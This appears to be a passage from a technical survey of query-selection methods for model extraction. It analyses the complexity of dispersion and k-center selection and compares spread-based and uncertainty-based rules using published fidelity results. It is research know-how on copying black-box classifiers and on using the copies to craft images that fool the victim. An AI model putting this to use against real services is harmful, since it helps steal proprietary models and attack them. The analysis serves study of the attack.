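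Wang and Kuo proved that max-min dispersion is NP-hard in the plane too. *Maximum Solow–Polasky Diversity Subset Selection Is NP-hard Even in the Euclidean Plane* (Emmerich, Pereverdieva and Deutz, 2026) bases its proof on the decision version of this problem, which is to decide whether k of a given set of points in the plane are all more than 1 apart from each other. The problem is no easier in higher dimensions, because any higher-dimensional space contains a plane. *Max-Min k-Dispersion on a Convex Polygon* (2022) lists no algorithm with an approximation factor better than 2 for arbitrary points in the plane, and calls the question open.

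Exact algorithms that exploit the geometry do not help at this scale. The one for max-min dispersion in the plane takes time n^O(√k). Even if the constant in the exponent were 1, a pool of n = 50,000 and a budget of k = 1,000 would need about 10^148 steps. The exact algorithm for k-center in d dimensions takes time n^O(d·k^(1−1/d)). For 512-dimensional embeddings, this bound is worse than the bound for trying every subset.

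A factor-of-2 guarantee can also be of very little use. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian cloud, two points typically lie about 32 apart, and the distances among the 1.25 billion pairs in a pool of 50,000 should range only from roughly 26 to 38. Any selection, even a random one, then has a covering radius within a factor of 1.5 of the best. Real embeddings have clusters and outliers, so their distances vary more and the guarantee does exclude some bad selections. It still does not show that the traversal beats random choice on a particular pool.

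### Sum-dispersion: from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2

The usual greedy rule for sum-dispersion resembles farthest-first traversal, but it adds the point with the largest *total* distance to the points already selected. On the eleven-point line, starting from 0, it adds 10. All the points in between then tie, each with a total distance of 10. If the rule takes 1, it then finds the best set, {0, 1, 9, 10}, with a sum of 38. If it takes 5, it ends with a sum of 34.

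Ravi and colleagues proved that this rule always reaches at least a quarter of the best sum, and gave an example in which it reaches barely more than half. Hassin, Rubinstein and Tamir proved that another algorithm, which adds points in pairs, always reaches at least half the best sum, a factor of 2. They conjectured that the simpler rule has the same guarantee, and Birnbaum and Goldman proved the conjecture twelve years later. Birnbaum and Goldman also showed that adding d points at a time gives a factor of (2p − 2)/(p + d − 2). For p = 1,000, adding pairs instead of single points lowers the factor only from 2 to 1.998.

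Borodin, Jain, Lee and Ye gave a much shorter proof in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*. Let O be the best set of p points, with distance sum D*, and suppose the greedy rule has so far selected i points, none of them in O. For a selected point s and any two points x and y in O, the triangle inequality gives d(s, x) + d(s, y) ≥ d(x, y). Adding this up over all pairs in O counts each distance from s exactly p − 1 times, so the distances from s to O total at least D*/(p − 1). For all i selected points together, the total is at least i·D*/(p − 1). At least one of the p points in O must account for its share of that, i·D*/(p(p − 1)), and the greedy rule adds a point at least as good. The gains over all steps then add up to at least

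D*/(p(p − 1)) × (0 + 1 + … + (p − 1)) = D*/2.

When the selected points overlap with O, a weighted combination of similar inequalities gives the same result. The first point adds nothing to the sum, so the proof holds for any starting point.

For general metrics, 2 is probably the limit here as well, but the evidence rests on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. In the graph with distances 1 and 2, a single line between two selected dots halves the smallest gap, but it hardly changes the sum of distances when 1,000 dots are selected, because that sum covers 499,500 pairs. A hardness proof therefore has to start from graphs where it is difficult to tell whether some set of p dots has no lines between them or every set of p dots has lines between nearly all its pairs. Borodin and colleagues derive this from the *planted clique* conjecture that no fast algorithm can find a sizeable group of mutually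 joined dots hidden in a random graph. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a proof that instead assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### For Euclidean distance, sum-dispersion is almost solvable

Sum-dispersion is far easier to approximate with Euclidean distance. Fekete and Meijer, in *Maximum Dispersion and Geometric Maximum Weight Cliques*, found a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for rectilinear distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate. Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen (2015), in *Max-sum diversity via convex programming*, extended this to all distances of *negative type*, which include Euclidean, rectilinear and cosine distance.

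A distance has negative type if, for any numbers b₁, …, bₙ that add up to zero,

sum over i, j of bᵢ bⱼ d(i, j) ≤ 0.

It follows that for two groups of equal size, the distances within the groups never add up to more than the distances between them. The graphs behind the factor-2 limit can break this rule. For example, if two groups of three dots have distance 2 within each group and 1 between the groups, the distances within the groups add up to 12 and those between them to only 9.

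The PTAS starts by allowing fractional selections. Each pool point i gets a weight xᵢ between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to the budget k, and the quantity to maximise is

f(x) = sum over i, j of xᵢ xⱼ d(i, j),

which is twice the distance sum when every weight is 0 or 1. By a theorem of Schoenberg, a distance has negative type exactly when there are vectors v₁, …, vₙ with d(i, j) = ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖². (For Euclidean distance, these vectors are not the embeddings themselves, since their *squared* distances have to equal d.) Multiplying out the square gives

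f(x) = 2k · (sum of xᵢ‖vᵢ‖²) − 2 · ‖sum of xᵢvᵢ‖².

The first term is linear in the weights and the second subtracts a squared length, so f is *concave*. It is shaped like a dome, with no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

This works only because the total weight is fixed. For two points at distance 1, f = 2x₁x₂. If both weights rise together from 0 to 1, f = 2t², which curves upward, but if they must add up to 1, f = 2t(1 − t), which curves downward. This is consistent with the finding that the distance sum is convex in a point's position, because here the points are fixed and only the weights vary.

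Standard methods can find the maximum of the concave function in polynomial time. The solution usually includes fractional weights, which Cevallos and colleagues round to 0 or 1, losing at most a fraction (4 + 2 ln k)/k of the sum, or 1.8% for a budget k of 1,000. If the budget is too small to keep this loss within the desired error, trying every subset of that size takes polynomial time. Together, the two cases give a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS).

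The convex program has one variable for every pool point, which makes it impractical for large pools. Cevallos and colleagues later got an even better guarantee from local search, a simpler method. It starts with any k points and repeatedly makes the one-for-one swap that raises the distance sum the most. On the order of k log k swaps are enough to reach 1 − 5/k of the best sum, in O(nk² log k) time for a pool of n points. A set that no single swap can improve has at least 1 − 4/k of the best sum. With k = 1,000, these guarantees are 99.5% and 99.6%.

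Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard. The theorem in the 2015 paper is about distances of negative type, a wider class than Euclidean distances, so it does not directly cover the Euclidean case. Its proof turns a graph into a pool in which joined dots are n/(n − 1) apart and all others are 1 apart, so the set with the largest sum of distances is the one with the most lines inside it. Finding that set is NP-hard. By Schoenberg's theorem, the square roots of these distances are Euclidean. They still take only two values, with the larger one for joined dots, so the best set stays the same and the proof also works for Euclidean distance.

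This construction needs more dimensions as the pool grows, so it does not settle how hard the exact problem is when the number of dimensions is fixed. That question hardly matters for a copier, since local search can get within half a percent.

The objective that best measures coverage is thus the hardest of the three to approximate. A copier can get close to the largest possible sum of distances, but even the largest sum can leave the middle of the pool without any queries, as in the eleven-point line.

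### The complexity claims for SSLExtraction

Luan and colleagues' SSLExtraction method applies sum-dispersion to model extraction. It embeds the pool with an encoder trained without labels, measures Euclidean distance between the embeddings, and selects p queries as follows.

1. Pick one pool point at random.
2. Keep adding the point with the largest total distance to those already selected, until there are p.
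3. Add a random unselected point, then drop whichever of the p + 1 points leaves the largest distance sum. Repeat this 100 times.

Luan and colleagues state that this selection problem is NP-complete, that it has "not even a polynomial-time approximation scheme", and that their algorithm has an approximation factor of 2. The second claim is wrong, and the proofs of the other two have gaps.

The PTAS published in 2015 covers exactly their problem. Their claim also doesn't follow from their theorem, because an NP-complete problem can still have a PTAS.

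Their hardness proof starts from the independent set problem and sets the distance between two dots to 0 if a line joins them and to 1 if not. If lines join a to b and b to c, but not a to c, then the distances from a to b and from b to c are 0 while the distance from a to c is 1, which violates the triangle inequality. The only graphs without such a trio consist of separate groups in which every dot is joined to every other dot in its group. The independent set problem is trivial for those graphs because taking one dot from each group solves it. The proof therefore shows hardness for arbitrary tables of numbers but not for Euclidean distance. The conclusion is still correct, by the square-root argument above.

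The factor of 2 also holds, although the proof assumes that the first two points are the farthest pair in the pool, while the algorithm starts from a random point. By the triangle inequality, the point farthest from any starting point is at least half as far away as the farthest pair are from each other, which is all the proof needs at this step. The proof by Borodin and colleagues, which allows any starting point, also covers the greedy stage. The swaps preserve the guarantee because the algorithm can always drop the point it has just added.

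A local optimum would guarantee at least 1 − 4/k of the best sum, which is much better than a factor of 2. Luan and colleagues describe their swaps as converging to a local optimum, but 100 swaps can replace at most 100 of 1,000 queries, and each swap brings in a random point, whereas the local search of Cevallos and colleagues looks for the best one. If the inequality Cevallos and colleagues use is adapted to random swaps, each swap closes, on average, at least 1/(n − k) of the remaining gap to 1 − 4/k of the best sum. For a pool of n = 50,000 and a budget of k = 1,000, 100 swaps are guaranteed to close only 0.2% of the gap on average. Guaranteeing an average of 99.5% of the best sum would take about 340,000 swaps.

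### Running costs for a pool of 50,000 and a budget of 1,000

Farthest-first traversal takes little computation if the copier stores, for every pool point, the distance to its nearest selected point. Each new selection then requires computing one distance per pool point, for a total of 50 million across all selections. With embeddings of 512 numbers, that is about 26 billion multiplications, which take under three seconds on a processor that does ten billion per second. The embeddings fill about 100 megabytes. The traversal doesn't need a full table of distances, which would take 10 gigabytes.

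The greedy rule for sum-dispersion takes the same amount of computation if the copier keeps a running total for each pool point and adds one distance to it at every step. Borodin and colleagues credit this observation to Birnbaum and Goldman. SSLExtraction's greedy stage, as printed, recomputes every total from scratch, which would require computing about 25 billion distances.

Running totals also make random swaps fast, at one or two thousand distance calculations each. The table gives the running time of each method at the speed assumed above.

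| Method | Guarantee | Distances | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest-first traversal | factor 2 for k-center and max-min dispersion | 50 million | 3 seconds |
| Greedy rule with running totals | half the best distance sum | 50 million | 3 seconds |
| 340,000 random swaps | 99.5% of the best sum, on average | 340 to 680 million | 17 to 35 seconds |
| 6,900 best swaps | 99.5% of the best sum | 340 billion | 5 hours |

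Faster algorithms exist, but they help little at this size. *Fast approximate ℓ-center clustering in high dimensional spaces* (2025) accepts a guarantee slightly worse than the factor of 2 for k-center in exchange for speed when there are many centres and many dimensions. For sum-dispersion, Zadicario and Milo (2026), in *Fast and Private Max-Sum Diversification*, examine only a random sample of the pool at each step. This reduces the number of evaluations from order nk to order n log k and lowers the guarantee only slightly below one half. However, they count summing a point's distances to the whole selected set as one evaluation, and that sum can include up to 1,000 distances. A copier who already keeps running totals might therefore save nothing.

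Preparing the embeddings can take far longer than selecting the queries. Luan and colleagues report that selection with 100 swaps took a few minutes, but training the encoder took about 3 hours on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images) and 18 hours on ImageNet, using one data-centre graphics processor.

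## Does covering the pool guarantee an accurate copy?

The argument for k-center depends on the upper bound that Sener and Savarese proved. They split the surrogate's expected loss on new inputs into three parts: its average loss on the queried points, the difference between that loss and its average loss on the whole pool, and the difference between its loss on the pool and on new inputs. Large networks usually fit their training labels almost perfectly and generalise well from a large sample, so Sener and Savarese concentrated on the second part.

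### The theorem and its proof

With probability at least 1 − γ,

gap ≤ r·(λ + μLC) + L·√(ln(1/γ) / 2n).

Here r is the covering radius, n the number of pool inputs, C the number of classes, L the largest possible loss on one input, and γ the probability that the bound fails. λ and μ are *Lipschitz constants*, meaning that if the input moves a distance t, the function's value changes by at most the constant times t. λ applies to the loss with the label held fixed, and μ applies to the class probabilities, which are the probabilities of each label at a given input.

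The last term is small, about 0.005 for a pool of 50,000, a maximum loss of 1 and γ = 5%. The number of labels does not appear in the guarantee, so a new label improves it only by reducing r.

The proof draws on work on nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Active Nearest Neighbors in Changing Environments* (Berlind and Urner, 2015). Each pool input x is at most r away from its nearest queried point s.

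1. Replace the class probabilities at x with those at s. Each of the C probabilities changes by at most μr and multiplies a loss of at most L, so the expected loss changes by at most μrLC.
2. Replace the loss at x with the loss at s, class by class. This changes it by at most λr.
3. The loss at s is zero, by assumption, because the surrogate fits the labels it was trained on.

The expected loss at x is therefore at most r(λ + μLC), and so is its average over the pool. The actual labels are random draws, so the last term of the bound allows for chance variation in the loss.

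The proof does not require S to be a k-center solution. Equilbey (2026) points out in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* that the theorem holds for any rule that chooses each point before its label is known, including random choice and uncertainty sampling. Those rules usually leave a larger radius, which weakens the guarantee, but a larger upper bound does not imply a larger loss.

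### How fast can the loss change?

For a network with m layers, Sener and Savarese give

λ = (√(C − 1) / C) · α^m,

where α is the largest sum of absolute input weights for any neuron. With 10 classes, ten layers and α = 1.5, this is 0.3 × 57.7, or about 17. With twenty layers it is about 1,000.

Their loss is the distance between two lists of probabilities, which cannot exceed √2. With λ = 17, the bound is therefore uninformative unless r is below about 0.08, even if μ is zero. In a pool of 2,000 MNIST handwritten digits, Equilbey measured a distance of 1.45 between the two most similar images, so leaving even one image unqueried would put the bound at 25 or more.

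The formula also gives too low a value, for two reasons. First, the softmax function, the network's final step, which produces the probabilities, changes fastest when two classes have probability ½ each, but the formula assumes this happens when all classes are equally likely. The correct factor is ½ for any number of classes, which raises 17 to 29. Second, α does not limit how much a layer can stretch straight-line distances. For example, a layer that copies one number to 100 neurons has α = 1 but multiplies distances by 10. The standard bound, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, multiplies the layers' *spectral norms*, the largest factors by which they can stretch a vector.

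Such products are usually far too large. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with the steepest change they could find at actual images. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, and further tests suggested that the true value was close to the smaller figure. The theorem may therefore hold with a much smaller λ than the formula gives, but computing the exact value is NP-hard.

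Sener and Savarese note that scaling down the weights can make α arbitrarily small without changing any predicted class. But this also flattens the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, each probability approaches 0.1 and the loss on every queried point approaches 0.95, so the zero-loss assumption fails.

A better way to reduce λ is to measure distance in an embedding, as Sener and Savarese did in their experiments. λ then depends only on the part of the surrogate after the embedding. *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) applies this argument to encoders trained without labels, where only the small final classifier has to be Lipschitz. The class probabilities must also be smooth in the embedding, and μ is large if the encoder puts inputs of different classes close together.

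### How fast can the class change?

Suppose every input has one fixed label, and let Δ be the distance between the two closest pool inputs with different labels. Between them, one class probability goes from 1 to 0, so μ is at least 1/Δ. Equilbey uses this to show that the bound stays below L, the largest possible loss, only if r is smaller than Δ/C. He measured these distances on two ten-class sets of handwritten digits.

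| Pool | Δ | Δ/10 | Closest pair, any labels | Share queried by k-center before r < Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (1,297 images) | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 53.9% |
| MNIST pixels (2,000 images) | 3.78 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 89.5% |

In both pools, Δ/10 is smaller than the distance between the two closest images, so the copier would have to query every image before the bound became informative.

The factor C comes from a loose step in the proof. Equilbey halves it with the same argument, and removes it when the labels are not random. Sener and Savarese used the factor to explain why their method did less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, but without it the theorem no longer supports that explanation. Sinha, Ebrahimi and Darrell (2019), in *Variational Adversarial Active Learning*, also describe the decline with more classes as a weakness of the method.

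Even then, the bound holds only if r < Δ. At that radius, every pool input has the same label as its nearest query, so copying that query's label would already label the whole pool correctly.

### The cost of dimension

Reducing the radius takes an enormous number of queries when the data fill many dimensions. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (Krieg and Sonnleitner, 2020) gives the standard volume argument. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, and k balls must cover the region that contains the data, so the best radius shrinks only as k^(−1/d). Halving it takes about 2^d times as many queries, which means 4 times as many in the plane, about 1,000 times in ten dimensions, and about 10^154 times in 512.

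Tripling the budget from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, the range that Pal and colleagues used, would reduce the radius by about 10% in ten dimensions and 0.2% in 512. Real embeddings may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, in which case d is the dimension of that surface. The pool is also finite, so unlike in a filled region, the radius reaches zero once the copier has queried every point.

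Adaptive methods face the same obstacle. *K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption* (2020) gives a guarantee for a nearest-neighbour learner that chooses its own queries. When the smoothness and margin parameters are both 1, the error above the best possible falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is now the number of labels. In ten dimensions, halving that error takes about 45 times as many labels.

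Sinha and colleagues object that distances in many dimensions are too similar to be informative, and select queries in a learned space with fewer dimensions. Agarwal et al. (2020), in *Contextual Diversity for Active Learning*, replace Euclidean distance with their own measure, and argue that it avoids the problem and keeps the core-set guarantee. The theorem allows other distances, but both Lipschitz conditions must hold for the new one.

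The radius may also be the wrong target, because accuracy and fidelity are averages over test inputs, whereas r depends only on the worst-covered input. Krieg and Sonnleitner studied how well a smooth function can be reconstructed from its values at k points. They found that uniformly random points leave somewhat larger gaps than the best arrangement, but that for many measures of average error, the error falls equally fast as k increases. *On the power of random information* (2019) proves a similar result for a class of functions with limited slope. In these settings, k-center can beat random choice by at most a constant factor, although that factor may depend on the dimension and could still be worth having.

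### When the labeller is a model

A victim model normally returns the same output for the same input. Neither Sener and Savarese nor Equilbey discusses copying a model, so the consequences for a copier are inferred from their theorems.

If the victim always gives the same answer to the same query, zero training loss is enough to satisfy the zero-loss assumption. Otherwise it may not be, because the proof needs zero loss for every label a queried point could have received, not only the one it did receive. Equilbey gives an example where zero training loss is not enough. Suppose every label is a coin flip and the surrogate can only predict the same class for every input. After one query, it has zero training loss and both Lipschitz constants are zero. The theorem then seems to guarantee almost no loss on the pool, but the surrogate is wrong about half the time.

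For fixed labels Equilbey also proves a stronger bound:

loss on the pool ≤ weighted training loss + (λ + μL)·r̄,

where r̄ is the *mean* distance from a pool input to its nearest query. The weighted training loss counts each queried point once for every pool input nearest to it. This version does not assume zero training loss, and it has no factor C and no term for random labels. Since the labels are the victim's answers, it is a statement about fidelity, not accuracy.

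Hard labels, however, jump at the victim's decision boundary. Two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close, so no finite μ works for all inputs. Within a given pool, μ is at least 1/Δ, and adding inputs can reduce Δ but never increase it. A larger pool may therefore give the copier a weaker guarantee at the same radius.

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, avoid μ altogether. They consider a surrogate that gives each input the label of its nearest query. If every input lies within r of a query, the surrogate's error is at most the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input within r. In other words, all its disagreements with the victim lie close to the victim's boundary. (Their full theorem also lets some inputs stay uncovered, and they use it to design a method for small budgets.)

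On a line from 0 to 1 with one hidden threshold, 50 evenly spaced queries have a covering radius of 0.01, so a surrogate that gives each point the label of its nearest query is wrong on at most 1% of the line. Only the nearest query on each side of the threshold affects where the surrogate puts the boundary, which is why binary search can reach the same accuracy with about 7 queries.

The guarantee can become useless in high dimensions. In the earlier example of 50,000 inputs from a 512-dimensional Gaussian, with a flat boundary through the centre, any unqueried input is at least about 26 from its nearest query. Practically every input is within 5 of the boundary, so the bound allows an error of 100%.

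Soft labels avoid the jump. Suppose the victim's probabilities change by at most a per unit of distance, the surrogate's change by at most b, and the two models' probabilities differ by at most e at the queries. By the triangle inequality, they differ by at most e + (a + b)r at any pool point within r of a query. The models can still disagree on the top class where the victim's two leading classes are nearly tied. Khromov and Singh also found, in a two-dimensional example, that a network's output changes fastest near its decision boundary, so a and b are likely to be largest there.

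Uncertainty sampling looks for queries near the boundary, where all these guarantees are weakest. But it uses the surrogate's boundary, which may miss whole regions that the victim labels differently. Coverage protects against this. Once the surrogate's boundary is roughly right, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a query far from it.

### Does a smaller radius go with a smaller loss?

A bound can be too loose to give useful numbers and still rank selections correctly. Equilbey tested this with k-center, random choice and a greedy form of k-medoids that reduces the mean distance r̄. All three started from the same seed set and had the same budget of up to 148 labels, including the seed set. He checked how often the selection with the smaller radius also had the smaller gap between pool and queried points.

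Whether a smaller radius went with a smaller gap depended on the data. It tended to at the larger budgets on the smaller digits pool, but on MNIST pixels and on two overlapping Gaussian classes, a smaller radius tended to go with a larger gap. On the MNIST pool, k-center left a larger mean distance than random choice because it used queries on isolated images. K-medoids gave a lower test error than random choice on both image pools under every distance tested. This fits the theory, since a bound based on the mean distance is tighter than one based on the maximum, as *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) had already noted.

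When Equilbey retrained a small network after each batch and measured distances in its hidden layer, k-center beat random choice on both image pools. But on MNIST the radius did not consistently predict the gap, so k-center's success there probably has another cause. His pools and models were small, and deep networks trained on larger pools may behave differently.

Sener and Savarese have some evidence that a smaller covering radius improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, their near-exact k-center solver gave slightly higher accuracy than farthest-first traversal. However, the solver could also leave outliers uncovered, which may account for some or all of the gain.

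*In Defense of Core-set* (Kim and Shin, 2022) keeps the farthest-first rule but takes more queries from sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, Kim and Shin found that inputs in sparse regions had higher entropy (correlation between density and entropy of −0.71), and argued that such inputs lie near the decision boundary. With 2,000 labels, their method reached 70.8% accuracy, against 62.4% for ordinary core-set selection and 59.9% for random choice. With 10,000 labels, the figures were 90.4%, 89.8% and 87.0%. *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances* (2022) similarly scales the distances by the model's uncertainty. Neither method minimises the original covering radius, so the theorem cannot explain why Kim and Shin's version did better.

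## Does spread beat uncertainty when copying image and text classifiers?

The covering theorem gives no reason to expect spread-out queries to beat uncertain ones, so the answer has to come from experiments. In *ActiveThief*, which later extraction papers often use as a baseline, Pal and colleagues copied six classifiers with the same procedure and compared several rules for choosing queries.

### The ActiveThief experiment

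Three of the victims classified images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The other three classified text: film-review sentences as positive or negative (MR), IMDB reviews in the same way, and news articles by topic (AG News). The copier had no data from any of these tasks. The image pool was the 120,000 ImageNet photographs described earlier, and the text pool was about 89,000 Wikipedia sentences.

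The victims returned only hard labels, and the query budgets ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 in steps of 5,000. Pal and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim so that a mismatch could not mask the effect of the selection rule. They measured fidelity on the victim's test set.

There are 30 comparisons between greedy k-center and entropy sampling, one for each of six victim models at each of five query budgets. K-center had higher fidelity in 21 of them (12 of 15 for images and 9 of 15 for text). The table gives the difference in fidelity in percentage points, with positive values where k-center did better.

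| Victim | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +1.16 | −1.77 | −0.30 | +0.52 | +0.57 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.84 | +1.50 | −0.02 | +0.49 | +1.51 | +0.86 |
| GTSRB | +3.59 | +7.11 | +3.52 | +2.20 | +0.44 | +3.37 |
| MR | −0.07 | +0.85 | +0.72 | −0.20 | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| IMDB | +4.19 | +0.84 | −1.54 | −0.52 | +0.73 | +0.74 |
| AG News | +0.40 | −2.45 | +0.74 | +0.01 | −1.08 | −0.48 |

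The widest gap was on the traffic signs at 15,000 queries, where k-center reached 81.03% and entropy sampling 73.92%. On AG News at 30,000 queries, entropy sampling led with 87.04% to k-center's 85.96%. Averaged over all 30 cells, fidelity was 82.4% for k-center, 81.6% for entropy sampling and 80.4% for random choice. K-center's average lead over entropy sampling shrank from 1.7 points at 10,000 queries to 0.4 at 30,000.

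Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. Pal and colleagues give one number per cell and don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. On IMDB, the fidelity of random choice fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. Extra random queries should not make a surrogate worse, so two runs can probably differ by four points by chance. Only two of the 30 differences in the table are larger than that.

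The number of wins is better evidence than any single cell. If the two rules were equally good and the cells independent, k-center would win 21 or more of 30 about 2% of the time. But five of the wins and more than two-thirds of the total margin come from the traffic signs. Without them, k-center wins 16 of 25 cells by an average of 0.3 points, and the chance of at least that many wins under the same assumptions is about 11%. The cells are also not fully independent, because the five budgets for each task use the same victim model.

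The earlier version of Pal and colleagues' work included a seventh victim, trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. On this victim, k-center beat entropy sampling at all five budgets, by 2.1 points on average. Both rules beat random choice by wider margins, k-center by 9.9 points and entropy sampling by 7.7.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether smaller batches help. With 10,000 queries, they doubled the rounds from 10 to 20, which halved the batch size. Fidelity rose by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, by 0.9 on MNIST and by 5.3 on Fashion-MNIST. They ran this test only for the best rule on each victim, which was never entropy sampling, so the results don't show how much near-duplicates in large batches hurt entropy sampling.

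### Spread over predictions

The k-center rule in *ActiveThief* compares the class probabilities that the surrogate predicts for each photograph or sentence. It therefore spreads the queries over predictions rather than over the inputs themselves. SSLExtraction instead uses embeddings from a separately trained encoder.

For a victim with two classes, such as the film-review classifiers, each prediction is a pair (p, 1 − p), so all predictions lie on one line segment. Two unrelated sentences count as near-duplicates if the surrogate gives each a 73% chance of being positive. The rule then does little more than pick inputs at evenly spaced levels of confidence.

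With more classes, the rule also favours uncertain inputs. Training on hard labels pushes the surrogate towards giving each labelled input nearly all its probability on one class. Suppose it has done this fully, and that every class has at least one labelled input. A pool input with probabilities p₁, …, p_C then lies at a squared distance of

1 − 2·max pᵢ + (p₁² + … + p_C²)

from its nearest labelled input. The sum of squares is never more than the largest probability, so the whole expression is at most 1 − max pᵢ, which is at most 1 − 1/C. It reaches that value only when all classes are equally likely, which is also where the entropy is highest. If the pool contains such an input, k-center and entropy sampling both pick it first.

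Entropy sampling next picks more inputs for which all classes look about equally likely. K-center has already covered that kind of prediction, so it picks the farthest remaining point. With ten classes, that point is close to a tie between two classes, such as cat and dog, and the picks after it are close to ties between other pairs. *ActiveThief* therefore compares entropy sampling with a rule that collects many kinds of uncertain input, rather than testing spread separately from uncertainty. Its k-center also depends on a half-trained surrogate in the early rounds, as entropy sampling does.

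### Filtering by uncertainty, then spreading

Pal and colleagues also combined the two ideas on purpose. In each round, they used DeepFool to shortlist the photographs closest to the surrogate's decision boundary, then ran k-center on the shortlist. The shortlist is as long as the total query budget, so with a budget of 10,000, k-center picks each round's 700 queries from 10,000 candidates. They tested this combination only on images because they did not adapt DeepFool to text.

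The combined rule had the highest fidelity in 8 of the 15 image cells, k-center alone in 5, and boundary distance alone in 2. Entropy sampling and random choice never had the highest fidelity. But over all 15 cells, the combined rule and k-center had the same average fidelity, 83.5%, and boundary distance alone averaged 83.0%.

The combined rule's performance seems to depend on the budget. At 10,000 queries, the smallest budget, it did worse than both of the rules it combines on all three image victims, and worse than random choice on CIFAR-10 (61.52% against 63.75%). At 30,000, the largest, it beat every other rule on all three. The length of the shortlist may be one reason. At the smallest budget, the filter relies on a surrogate trained on few labels to discard nine-tenths of the 100,000 photographs available for training queries, whereas at the largest it discards only seven-tenths and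 the surrogate is better. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the combined rule won at every budget, including 10,000.

The ranking changes when the copy is used for reconnaissance, here to make altered images that fool the victim. On MNIST, these images fooled it 59.55% of the time when boundary distance had chosen the queries, 53.08% with the combined rule, 49.77% with random choice and 47.75% with k-center. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the four rules were within about 1.5 points of one another. K-center's gains in fidelity therefore did not make the copy better at producing such images.

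The type of label mattered more than the choice of rule. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, switching from hard to soft labels raised fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29%, while the best and worst of the five rules differed by 2.7 points. With hard labels, k-center needed 30,000 queries to do slightly better, at 78.26%.

### More classes and a larger pool

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) report a comparison on victims with more classes. The four victims are ResNet-34 networks, which are standard 34-layer image classifiers, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and CUBS-200 (200 bird species). The pool is the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million photographs, and the budget is 30,000 hard labels. The table gives fidelity in percent.

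| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| Entropy | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| K-center | 75.71 | 42.77 | 61.19 | 37.68 |
| Ensemble entropy | 82.97 | 49.90 | 64.92 | 41.68 |
| Ensemble entropy with k-center | 82.64 | 50.44 | 69.65 | 50.17 |

K-center beat entropy sampling on all four victims, mainly because entropy sampling did worse than random choice on all of them. Compared with random choice, k-center was barely different on three victims and worse on CIFAR-10. On accuracy, random choice beat k-center on every victim except CUBS-200.

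Entropy sampling also fell further behind random choice as the number of classes grew, from 1.6 points with 10 classes to 4.9 with 256. That may be because the highest-entropy photographs resemble none of the victim's classes, so their hard labels would be close to arbitrary. A larger pool would make this worse. In each round, entropy sampling selects the most uncertain 0.2% of the pool, or 2,700 of 1.2 million photographs. At the same budget, Pal and colleagues selected about 2% of their pool in each round, so their selections included less uncertain examples.

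The last two rows of the table test whether adding spread to uncertainty helps. Jindal and colleagues train five surrogates with different architectures, average their predicted probabilities, and query the photographs where this average has the highest entropy. The final copy is a majority vote of the five, so these rows are not comparable with the three above them. Adding k-center to the ensemble rule barely changed fidelity on CIFAR-10 (−0.3 points) and CIFAR-100 (+0.5), but raised it by 4.7 points on Caltech-256 and 8.5 on CUBS-200.

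Black-Box Dissector, an earlier extraction method that Jindal and colleagues use as a baseline, shows a similar pattern. Adding k-center lowered its score by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, but raised it by 2.7 on Caltech-256 and 9.4 on CUBS-200. Jindal and colleagues suggest that k-center helps on CUBS-200 because the bird species in it differ only subtly. That is plausible, but they report no repeated runs and did not vary the number of classes and the similarity between classes separately.

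In the figures quoted for reconnaissance on CIFAR-10, uncertainty sampling did better than k-center. Altered images that fooled a ResNet surrogate also fooled the victim model 63.56% of the time when entropy sampling had chosen the queries, and 57.44% of the time when k-center had.

### Budgets below 10,000

K-center did worse in a comparison that used smaller query budgets. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) compares its method with k-center, entropy sampling, margin sampling, least confidence and random choice. Its k-center rule measures distance between the surrogate's embeddings of the inputs, not between the surrogate's predicted probabilities. The victims again returned hard labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

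| Victim and surrogate | Pool | Queries | K-center | Entropy | Random | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on MNIST | handwritten letters | 1,863 | 47.6 ± 6.3 | 49.4 ± 4.2 | 46.9 ± 5.7 | 74.0 ± 6.0 |
| Logistic regression on MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 56.3 ± 8.0 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 81.1 ± 0.6 |
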